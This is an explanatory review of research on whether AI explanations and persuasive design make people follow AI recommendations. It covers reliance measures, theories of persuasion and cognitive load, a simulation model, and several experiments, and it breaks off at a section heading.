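# Do explanations and persuasive design make people follow AI recommendations, and how much information is too much?

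## What following an AI recommendation means and how it is measured

Many AI systems give a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. A program may advise a doctor to remove a mole, a scoring model may advise a bank to refuse a loan, and a chatbot may tell someone to see a lawyer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers have often asked for this arrangement in lending, hiring and healthcare because they expect a human to catch the system's mistakes.

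People reject some good AI recommendations and accept some bad ones, and designers try to influence which ones they follow. Designers may add an explanation, which is any information shown with a recommendation about why the AI made it. They may also use persuasive design, which is wording, framing or interface choices meant to make users more likely to follow a recommendation. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that deceives people or bypasses their reasoning. Explanations and persuasive design can both increase the number of recommendations people follow, but this improves decisions only if most of the additional recommendations they follow are right. Much of the research on this subject is about how to determine whether they are.

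### Following and trusting

Compliance, also called adherence or reliance, means acting on an AI recommendation that one is free to reject. It is a behaviour, so experimenters can observe it. Trust is the user's belief that the system is competent and honest, and researchers measure it with questionnaires.

Trusting an advisor and following its advice often go together, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank advisor. A customer may distrust the advisor and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the advisor in general and turn down one piece of advice that looks mistaken. In the mole example, a doctor who thinks highly of the program may ignore its advice to operate because the patient has just mentioned scratching the spot last week. A colleague who thinks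 little of the program may still follow that advice because an unnecessary biopsy does little harm and a missed melanoma can kill.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for following a system that have little to do with trust, including saving time, reducing workload and curiosity about what the system can do. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. Researchers therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire in place of counting how often people follow recommendations.

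Some studies ask participants about their future behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chat interface for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", the participants' stated willingness to use the system for later tasks. This is closer to behaviour than a trust score is, but participants are still predicting what they will do.

Whether compliance is good depends on whether the recommendation is correct. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, underreliance is rejecting a correct one, and appropriate reliance is following correct recommendations and overriding wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for a series of decisions in which a person follows a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing the AI a task that one should have kept as overreliance.

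A serious objection to judging each decision by whether the recommendation turned out to be right is that this can penalize people for making the best choice available to them. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, the doctor alone in 70%, and nothing in the patient's file helps the doctor tell when the AI is wrong. The doctor does best by always following the AI, but one decision in ten will then count as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that defining overreliance this way leads to contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow it too little. Yet most of their errors turn out to be wrong recommendations they accepted, which looks like following it too much.

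Guo and colleagues propose defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and comparing this with what an ideally rational person would do with the same information. They divide the resulting loss in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. The distinction matters for design because telling users how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but to choose the right occasions they must look harder at each case or get better information about it. Most studies still use the simpler terms, which let researchers count errors correctly but not tell whether a user who accepted bad advice could have known it was bad.

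### Kinds of explanation

Experimenters have tested several kinds of explanation, and results for one kind may not apply to another. The table gives an invented example of each kind for the same recommendation, that a doctor should remove a mole and send it for biopsy.

| Kind of explanation | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| List of influential factors | Uneven border and 8 mm width weighed towards removal; even colour weighed against |
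| Heat map on the image | The photograph, with the lower left edge of the mole in red |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier photographs of moles that looked alike, two of which proved to be melanoma |
| Stated probability | Probability of melanoma: 71% |
| Narrative explanation | "This mole is wider than most harmless ones and its border is uneven on one side. The even colour is reassuring but does not rule out melanoma." |

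Software can produce a list of factors by deleting or changing one input at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes. Other methods use the model's internal calculations, or fit a much simpler model that imitates the original for cases close to the one in question. The same kind of scoring can be applied to regions of an image and displayed as a heat map, or to the words in a text, with the important ones highlighted. These displays show the doctor which parts of the input the program relied on, but not how it used them. When the explanation is instead a set of similar past cases, the doctor has to compare them with the present patient and draw the conclusion.

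A stated probability shows how sure the system is but gives no reason for the recommendation. Studies test it alongside explanations because it is also meant to help users decide whether to follow the recommendation. A narrative explanation is ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model, that can combine all the other forms in a few sentences.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation seems sensible to a reader, whether it helps the reader do the task, and whether it matches how the model reached its answer, which Sun calls faithfulness. A fluent paragraph about the mole's border may have little to do with the program's calculation, and the doctor cannot tell this from the paragraph. If such an explanation makes the doctor more willing to operate, compliance has increased without the doctor learning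 anything about the program.

### What the measures of compliance count

Experiments on compliance use two designs. In a one-step design, participants see the case and the recommendation together and decide once. In a two-step design, participants first answer alone, then see the recommendation and may revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used the two-step design and four used the one-step design, including some that used both.

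The simplest measure is agreement, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the user's first answer, so it works in either design and with records from a real workplace. But people often match the recommendation because they would have given the same answer without it. If a user would match the AI in 70 of 100 cases without its advice and matches it in 76 with the advice, agreement is 76%, but the advice may have changed only six decisions.

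Switching avoids this by excluding cases where the user's first answer already matched the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of decisions in which the user changed to the AI's answer, divided by the number in which the two disagreed at first. For the user above, that is six out of 30, or 20%, which suggests light compliance even though the other measure suggests heavy compliance for the same behaviour.

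Switching also has drawbacks. It misses any effect the AI has on people who already agree with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they shared its conclusion. Measuring switching also requires people to answer before seeing the advice, which many real jobs don't involve and which may change what they do next, since they can become attached to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which participants sorted everyday images with help from AI models that were right in about 59% of cases on average. Participants who had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice followed it less than those who saw it straight away, and their final answers were less accurate.

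For numerical estimates researchers use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who values a flat at €300,000, hears €400,000 from an AI and settles on €350,000 has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. The weight cannot be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by the difference between them, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A person who starts at €398,000, hears €400,000 and drops to €394,000 gets a weight of −2 for a small change. Averages can also mislead, since a group averages 0.5 if everyone goes halfway or if half adopt the advice and half ignore it. Only one of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported weight of advice, because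 nearly all of them asked participants to choose between categories.

None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. If the flat is really worth €320,000, the person who moved halfway has gone from an error of €20,000 to one of €30,000, but the weight of advice is still 0.5. Schemmer and colleagues therefore divide the cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed into two groups. When the user was wrong at first and the advice was correct, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the advice. When the user was right at first and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user kept their own answer.

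An intervention can make people more likely to switch to correct advice but less able to resist wrong advice, and a single switching rate would combine the two effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with similar examples produced more switching to correct advice than explanations that only listed features, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. But participants who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than participants who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. These ranges are wide, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

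### When more compliance means better decisions

In a task with two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation thereby picks the right answer. The user's accuracy then depends on three numbers. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the rate at which the user follows the AI when it is right, and w the rate at which the user follows it when it is wrong:

user's accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

The product p·c is the share of all cases in which the user follows a correct recommendation, and (1 − p)(1 − w) is the share in which the user overrides a wrong one. An explanation raises accuracy only if p times the rise in c exceeds (1 − p) times the rise in w.

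Suppose users make 100 decisions and the AI is right in 80. Without an explanation, they follow 75% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they follow 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The table shows the results for this AI and for one that is right in 95 cases.

| AI accuracy | Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
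|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 | 72 |
| 80% | Yes | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 | 72 |
| 95% | No | 71.25 of 95 | 2 of 5 | 73.25 | 74.25 |
| 95% | Yes | 76 of 95 | 3 of 5 | 79 | 78 |

With the 80% AI, the explanation leads users to follow eight more recommendations, four right and four wrong, so their accuracy doesn't change. But they now accept 50% more wrong recommendations. A designer would miss this by looking only at compliance, which makes the explanation seem like a success, or only at accuracy, which makes it seem to have no effect.

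With the 95% AI, the same explanation raises accuracy by 3.75 percentage points, because the rise in c adds 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points and the rise in w subtracts 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. With the 60% AI, the rise in c adds 3 points and the rise in w subtracts 8, so accuracy falls by 5 points. In general, an explanation lowers accuracy when the rise in w is more than p ÷ (1 − p) times the rise in c. This threshold is 1.5 times at 60%, four times at 80% and 19 times at 95%. An explanation can therefore lower accuracy in an experiment with a weak model even though the same change in behaviour would raise it with a strong one.

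This calculation holds c and w fixed, but real users adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people followed highly skilled AI agents too much and less skilled ones too little. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In the example with the 95% AI, users with an explanation still accept three of the five wrong recommendations instead of two, and in medicine that one extra case could outweigh several of the others.

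The users in the example would also have done better by following the AI every time, which would have given them 80 or 95 correct decisions. To beat the AI, a person must override more of its wrong recommendations than its correct ones, and this gets harder as the AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if the AI's accuracy is p, a person who follows less than 2p − 1 of its recommendations is always less accurate than the AI. A person must therefore follow at least 80% of the recommendations to match an AI that is right in 90% of cases, and at least 90% to match one that is right in 95%.

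Above that minimum, the compliance rate alone is a poor guide to the outcome. If an AI is right in 70% of cases and a user follows 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A user who picks at random which 70% to follow can expect 58%. In short experiments, a user can also beat the AI by chance. If the AI is right in seven of ten decisions and the user follows seven recommendations at random, the user is more accurate than the AI about 18% of the time.

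Schoeffer and colleagues apply the same analysis to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right in about 67% of cases. Participants with static explanations followed about 86% of its recommendations and were correct in 61.5% of cases, less often than the AI alone. In terms of the rates above, they followed roughly 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, so their overrides were slightly worse than random. Accuracy was no better with interactive explanations, which users could explore, at 60.7%. Participants with these explanations followed about 86% of the right recommendations and 92% of the wrong ones, so most of the additional compliance was with wrong recommendations.

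Overall gains in appropriate reliance can also occur without people getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested advice based on several kinds of data, natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations improved people's ability to tell the two apart.

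These measures assume that a recommendation is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. Language models' answers often don't fit this assumption. Ibrahim and colleagues note that they can be partly correct, or concern matters such as relationships and careers, where there is no agreed standard of correctness. A user may also keep part of a chatbot's advice, rewrite part and ignore the rest, and then neither c nor w has an obvious value. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for such cases.

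## What theories of persuasion and mental effort predict

Most of the theories behind the experiments come from decades of earlier psychological research on why people accept or reject a message. They differ on whether an explanation makes people follow more AI recommendations, and on whether the additional recommendations people follow will be right. Most of them can also be made to fit almost any result after the fact, so they are useful only where they rule out some results in advance.

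### Weighing the reasons or using a cue

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message changes people's minds. On the central route, people think about the reasons in the message and compare them with what they already know. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments, without judging the arguments themselves. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think about the message, and cues matter more when they lack either motivation or ability. The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar account, in which people who don't analyse a message fall back on rules of thumb, such as that a longer message is a stronger one.

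*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes a classic test in which 145 students heard a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam. Half learned that the exam might start the following year, and half that it might start in ten years. The recording gave either eight strong arguments, with statistics, or eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The students also learned that the proposal came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a high-school class. Those who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, and the others mainly to who had written the proposal.

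The experimenters kept the number of arguments constant because an earlier experiment by Chaiken had compared messages with two and six arguments, and a listener can notice that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them. AI explanations have the same ambiguity, since a paragraph that lists six features of a mole gives the doctor more to check but also looks more thorough.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested whether longer arguments persuade people more when the content is essentially the same. In their study, 120 students read an interview with someone who argued against environmental preservation. The interview contained three arguments of about 160 words each, or versions about half as long with essentially the same information. Students who had earlier listed few facts and experiences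 on the topic moved about 1.5 points further towards the speaker's position, on a 15-point scale, after the long version than after the short one. For students who had listed many, length made a difference of only about 0.1 points, and strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. This contrast between the groups is uncertain, because the overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not statistically significant.

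The two-route account predicts that an explanation can raise compliance among people who have not understood it. This should hold for wrong recommendations as well as right ones, because a language model can write a long, fluent and confident paragraph for either. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely analyse each explanation because doing so takes effort. Instead, they form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can make it seem more competent. Some experiments on persuasive wording have tested explanations that give no usable reasons. The prediction would fail if such explanations left compliance unchanged even among users with little knowledge or motivation to think.

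Users' accuracy doesn't show which route they took, because following an accurate AI more often can raise accuracy even if users get no better at telling good advice from bad. A better test is to argue against the decision afterwards, since Petty and Cacioppo expect views formed on the central route to last longer and withstand counterarguments better. A doctor who agreed to remove the mole because of its uneven border should be harder to talk out of it than one who was impressed by the length of the explanation.

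An experiment can also change which route to persuasion participants take. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that people avoid mental effort unless something motivates or forces them to make it. Participants asked to evaluate explanations have to think about them, but users who only want to make a decision may not do so.

A weakness of the theory is that the same feature can serve as an argument, act as a cue or change how much people think. A researcher can therefore use it to explain any result, whether longer explanations raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged. To make the theory refutable, researchers have to measure people's motivation and knowledge beforehand, as Wood and colleagues did with knowledge, and predict which people will respond to which features.

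Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) raise a deeper objection. They argue that persuasion has only one route, because a speaker's expertise and arguments are both evidence for a conclusion. On this view, a doctor who follows a program because of its good record is reasoning from evidence, and may be right to do so if nothing in the file shows when the program errs. It then matters how reliable the cue is. A record of accuracy is a good guide to whether a recommendation is right, but the doctor can learn nothing from the length of an explanation if the software writes a paragraph of the same length for every mole.

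### How much information people can handle

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to improve teaching. The theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds information while a person is using it. A common estimate of its capacity is about four items. People perform worse when a task and its presentation demand more than this. An explanation can increase the load, because users must read it and compare it with the case, or reduce it by saving them from searching for the part that matters.

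*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) found that all five kinds of explanation it tested reduced mental effort. In the experiment, 246 prospective physicians judged from chest X-rays whether patients had COVID-19, using an AI model that had been right in 96% of test cases. Each participant did the task once without an explanation and once with each kind. Without an explanation, their median rating of mental effort was 6 on a seven-point scale, and they were right in 49% of cases. With an account of how the model worked in general, the figures were 5 and 55%. With an outline of the area the model had relied on, they were 2 and 87%. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) also reports lower mental demand after explanations were added to an optimization program.

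Less effort does not always mean better understanding. With an AI as accurate as Herm's, a participant could save effort and get more answers right by accepting whatever the outline seemed to support. Herm acknowledges that short decision times may be a sign of overreliance.

The inverted-U account predicts that users' decisions improve with more information up to a point, then get worse. Without an explanation, users may have no way to spot a mistake. Some information helps them, but too much detail hides what they need. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defines information overload as input that exceeds a system's capacity to process it, and notes that it can occur even when all the information is relevant.

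Neither theory predicts where the peak will fall, because there is no common unit for comparing a list of five factors, a 50-word paragraph and a heat map. Capacity also depends on what the user knows. A dermatologist may take in an uneven border, a width of 8 mm and an even colour as one familiar pattern, while a student must hold three separate facts in mind. Franklin cites one study in which people generally found more detailed explanations less useful and less trustworthy, and another in which people with a background in AI got more out of numerical explanations than others did. The kind of information matters too. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which compared several levels of explanation in breast cancer care, attributes an increase in load in one condition to the kind of information that condition added.

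The inverted-U account is hard to refute because it doesn't specify where the peak is. Its defenders can say that an experiment stopped before the peak if accuracy rises with every increase in information, or that it started past the peak if accuracy falls throughout. Results can count against the account only if its defenders predict how the peak will move. The peak should come at a smaller amount of information for novices, people with less working memory and people under time pressure. An experiment must also compare at least three amounts, as René Kizilcec's 2016 study of a grading algorithm did, to show a peak.

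### Resistance to being pushed

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. A doctor whose screen says "You must remove this mole" may refuse partly because of the wording, even if the advice is good. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke reactance when it contradicts a person's first idea, and they suggest showing recommendations only on request.

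Self-determination theory, developed by psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people need to feel competent, to feel connected to others and to feel that their actions are their own. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that AI help can make people feel more competent by supplying ready answers, but can also weaken their sense that the decision is theirs.

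Reactance should make people reject a pushy system's advice or even do the opposite, which would lower the compliance rate. Self-determination theory also allows that people may comply but lose interest and stop reading the system's explanations, which would not be visible in the compliance rate. It predicts that people stay more engaged when the system gives a reason and makes clear that they may refuse.

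Reactance, or resistance to feeling pushed, also seems to conflict with the two-route account, in which an authoritative tone can raise compliance. Both effects may occur, so experimenters need to measure compliance and also ask users whether they felt pushed. If users feel pushed by a message but comply as often as with a neutral one, the prediction from reactance is wrong. Where the prediction is right, resistance can do harm, because people who reject advice for its tone reject good advice too.

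### A model in which explanations wear down the sense of control

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, published in January, combine limited mental capacity with the sense of control. They propose that explanations lead users to question their own judgement, which takes up working memory. When the load exceeds capacity, users feel less in control and eventually stop using the AI. The main equation describes how the sense of control, A, changes over a short time dt:

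dA = μ(I)·A·dt + σ·A·dW

I is the amount of information, from 0 to 5, and μ(I) is the rate at which the sense of control grows or shrinks at that amount. The second term adds random ups and downs, such as lapses of attention, with σ setting their size. The rate depends on the information as follows:

μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05·I − 0.01·I²

A starts at 1, and one unit of time stands for about ten minutes. Without an explanation, the sense of control grows at a rate of 10% per unit. It grows at 4% at information level 1, shrinks at 4% at level 2, and shrinks at 26% at level 4. Growth turns into decline at a level of about 1.53.

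Users stop using the AI when A falls to a disengagement boundary, B = 0.9 − 0.1·WM, where WM is the number of items they can hold in working memory. Someone who can hold four items stops when A reaches 0.5, which takes about 25 minutes on average at level 4. Someone who can hold two lasts about 13 minutes, and someone who can hold six lasts about 43. Working memory affects only how much loss of control people tolerate, not how fast they lose it, although cognitive load theory suggests that people with less capacity become overloaded sooner.

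The case for adapting the amount of information rests on a trade-off between decision quality, distress at losing control and the cost of providing information. In the model, the best policy is to provide information at the maximum rate while its benefit exceeds its cost, and none otherwise. Margondai and Mouloua compared this policy with two fixed ones in 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Policy | Final sense of control | Simulated users who stop | Decision quality |
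|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.99 | 47% | 7.8 |
| Maximum information | 0.50 | 96% | 6.4 |
| No information | 1.97 | 10% | 4.1 |

The adaptive policy produces the best decisions, but the comparison leaves out a policy of giving a fixed, moderate amount of information, which might do nearly as well without monitoring users' mental states. In the equations, withholding explanations stops I from rising, but only random variation can lower it, so a user above 1.53 tends to keep losing control after the explanations stop.

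Margondai and Mouloua's results all come from simulation. The simulated sessions closely matched the equations, which shows that the calculations were consistent but not that people behave this way. They say that a test with human participants is under way. The model's only human data come from earlier studies, which they used to choose its form and numbers, and some of these studies give it little support. They cite 55% accuracy with general explanations and 81–87% with explanations of single cases as findings about physicians from Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021). That paper, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, studies the trade-off between models' performance and explainability. The figures match those in Herm's later experiment, where every kind of explanation reduced mental effort. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues for an inverted U, but that experiment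 reports none, and its participants found the task easier with AI help than without it.

The model assumes a peak in decision quality by setting quality at 10·I·exp(−0.04·I²), a formula that rises and then falls whatever users do. The formula peaks at about 3.5, but the peak is at 2.0 in the paper's table of results. The main equation also gives an average sense of control of about 0.07 after 100 minutes at level 4, while the table lists 0.45. Figures such as the 25 minutes therefore illustrate the idea and are not estimates for a designer to use.

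The idea can still be tested. It predicts that, over a session, people who get more detailed explanations will report less and less control and stop using the AI sooner, and that people with more working memory will keep using it longer. The experiments in which explanations reduced effort are evidence against the assumption that more information always adds to mental load, but they did not track the sense of control over time.

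Margondai and Mouloua compare the sense of control to a battery that explanations drain. In the June follow-up, Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier theories in which self-control runs down this way have not replicated reliably. They now distinguish attention from skill. Attention changes over minutes or hours and recovers when people receive less information and actively re-engage, while skill fades over weeks to years without practice.

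### Feeling in control and deciding for one's own reasons

The quantity A in the January model is a feeling, which Margondai and Mouloua propose measuring by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I feel I have control over my decisions". A person can have this feeling without exercising the capacity for self-determination, which *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) describes as the element that all theories of autonomy share. For example, a doctor who accepts every recommendation may feel fully in charge without ever considering whether there is a reason to operate.

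Conversely, a doctor who reads that the program gave weight to the mole's border may wonder whether she overlooked it. She feels less sure of herself, but she is now considering a reason she had missed. In the January model, this kind of self-questioning is what reduces autonomy. In its simulations, users who get no information feel most in control and make the worst decisions.

In June, Margondai and colleagues accepted the distinction and warned that a design may restore "the experience of agency without its substance". A better way to test whether people decide for their own reasons would be to change the evidence behind those reasons. For example, if the doctor chose surgery because of the uneven border, she should reconsider when a clearer photograph shows that the border is smooth.

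### Nudging a choice or building a skill

A nudge changes how a choice is presented to influence what people do, without removing any options. A boost gives people knowledge or skills that help them choose for themselves. Franklin applies this distinction to AI explanations. Suppose a program recommends removing a mole. An explanation of that single recommendation, such as a list of the factors that counted towards it, is closer to a nudge because it supplies a little relevant information at the moment of decision. An explanation of which features the program relies on across all moles is closer to a boost. So is a statement of what would have changed its advice, for example that it would not have recommended removal if the mole had been 5 mm wide.

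If a general explanation builds a skill, doctors who saw one should keep more of their improvement once the AI is removed than doctors who saw explanations of single cases. To test this, Franklin proposes assigning doctors at random to detect pneumonia on X-rays with no AI, with an AI alone, or with an AI and one of the two kinds of explanation, then retesting them two weeks later without help. Franklin would take unchanged performance at the retest as a sign of learning, but doctors whom the AI never helped would also show no change, so the retest results need to be compared with those of the group that had no AI.

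This classification is a hypothesis. An explanation of a single case might also teach a doctor which signs to look for. A boost also depends on users noticing it and wanting to learn, so it may fail with the people who rely on cues. Even if it works, a single-session study may not show the benefit. In Herm's experiment, the general explanation took more effort and led to far fewer correct answers than the outline on the image, but Herm did not test what participants could do later on their own.

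| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-route account | Among users with little knowledge or motive, longer explanations raise compliance even without better reasons | These users respond to the quality of the reasons and not to length |
| Cognitive load theory | Explanations that save searching help; those that exceed working memory hurt | Added load makes no difference to performance, even for people with little working memory |
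| Inverted-U account | Decisions improve and then worsen as information increases, with an earlier peak for novices | Across a wide range of amounts, novices and experts show no peak or the same one |
| Reactance | Wording that feels pushy lowers compliance with right and wrong advice | Users feel pushed but comply as often as with neutral wording |
| Self-determination theory | Giving reasons and stressing the freedom to refuse keeps users engaged | Users engage just as much with controlling wording |
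| Margondai and Mouloua's model | More information wears down felt control over a session, and people with less working memory stop sooner | Felt control stays level or rises, or working memory does not affect when people stop |
| Nudging versus boosting | General and "what would have changed the advice" explanations leave more skill behind once the AI is gone | Users who saw explanations of single cases do as well or better when retested without the AI |

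## Experiments that compare a recommendation with and without an explanation

To measure the effect of an explanation, experimenters give some people an AI's recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation. Any difference between the groups should then come from the explanation. Some experiments measure only whether people with explanations follow the AI more. Others include enough wrong recommendations to show whether people follow the correct ones and reject the wrong ones.

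### Whether explanations raise compliance

Kühl, Meske and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Explainability and AI Literacy in User Compliance*, reported that people followed an AI's estimates clearly more when they also saw an explanation. They asked 562 people to guess the ages of strangers in photographs. Everyone guessed five ages alone and then five more with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was an image-recognition network whose estimates were off by about 2.9 years on average. Two of the three groups then guessed another five ages with both the estimate and an explanation. One of these groups saw a bar chart of the probabilities the network gave to the 40 most likely ages. The other saw the photograph with a green overlay on the areas that supported the estimate and a red one on any areas that counted against it.

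Kühl and colleagues measured compliance as the average gap between a participant's guess and the AI's, with a smaller gap meaning more compliance. The gap shrank when explanations appeared, both in the group that saw the bar chart and in the group that saw the overlay. Both groups also ended up closer to the AI's guesses than the control group, which never saw an explanation.

However, the control group left before the last round, so everyone who saw explanations had also had more practice with the AI. They may have moved closer to its estimates because they were used to it. A control group that did the last round with estimates alone would have shown how much of the change came from practice. As with agreement, people can also come close to an accurate AI's answer without being influenced by it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations themselves raise compliance.

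It also examined AI literacy, asking participants to rate their skill with AI and how often they used it. Participants with higher AI literacy scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of the AI's purpose and workings, and those with higher questionnaire scores complied more. But among participants with the same questionnaire score, those with higher AI literacy complied less. This second effect was larger (−0.19 in standardized units, against about +0.05 for the effect through understanding), so overall the more literate participants followed the AI less. Kühl and colleagues suggest that these participants were more aware that AI makes mistakes.

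The kind of explanation mattered only for people with higher AI literacy. Kühl and colleagues conclude that explanations don't affect compliance among people with low AI literacy. But their analysis compared the bar chart with the overlay, so it shows only that neither worked detectably better for these people, and both might have worked equally well.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* has a better comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to four groups of 60 and asked them whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, advised them and was right about 12 of the 16 cars. Participants who also saw its short written explanation followed 74.6% of the correct recommendations, compared with 69.9% for those who did not. Participants overrode wrong recommendations about equally often with explanations (37.7%)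 and without them (40.0%).

Participants followed correct advice 4.7 percentage points more often, which adds 0.75 × 4.7 = 3.5 points to accuracy under the formula given earlier. They also followed wrong advice 2.3 points more often, which subtracts 0.25 × 2.3 = 0.6 points, for a net gain of about 2.9 points. The increase was about twice as large for correct advice, but each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because it was significant only on a one-sided test (p = .025).

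The same experiment shows that compliance can rise for a bad reason. Some participants saw two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the car's photographs and the other only on its specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was more likely to be right. When the verdicts agreed, participants who could see them followed 80.0% of correct recommendations and overrode 25.0% of wrong ones, compared with 70.8% and 37.5% for those who could not. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. This response to a cue is consistent with the two-route account.

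Participants in all four groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, since their accuracy ranged from 62% to 67% and the AI's was 75%. They rejected about 31% of the recommendations, and about two-thirds of those they rejected were correct.

Explanations can also lower compliance. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, reports a 2022 experiment in which 609 people ran a simulated bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. Daily demand varied at random, between 450 and 550 loaves for half the participants and between 50 and 950 for the others. In 30 of the rounds, all but a control group could replace their own order with one from an algorithm that learned from past sales. By the last five of those rounds, the algorithm's orders were within about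 3% of the best possible quantity.

| What participants saw with the recommended order | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% |
| Why the algorithm makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| The algorithm's profits beside their own | 48.2% |

The drop in compliance was statistically significant for people who saw both explanations and just short of significant for people who saw only the calculation. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who see the steps come to believe they can calculate a better order themselves, which they call computational overconfidence. Consistent with this, showing the calculation lowered compliance more when demand was steady (from 40.1% to 29.9%) than when it was erratic (from 50.1% to 46.1%), but this difference was not statistically significant.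 Alternatively, the algorithm may have looked crude once people saw how it worked.

Rejecting the advice was usually a mistake. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and participants would have earned about 10% more on average by following it every time. The loss from not doing so was about 27% with erratic demand but only 3% with steady demand. The calculation therefore reduced compliance most when demand was steady, where ignoring the algorithm reduced earnings least. Participants with erratic demand followed the algorithm more often than those with steady demand (48.3% against 37.5%) but trusted it less afterwards (3.8 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), another case in which compliance and trust did not move together.

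The car and bread experiments tested different kinds of explanation, so their results don't contradict each other. In the car experiment, GPT-5.1 gave reasons for its verdict on one car, which could make that verdict more convincing. In the bread experiment, participants learned the procedure behind all the recommendations, and people may try to improve on a procedure that looks simple.

### Whether people follow the right recommendations

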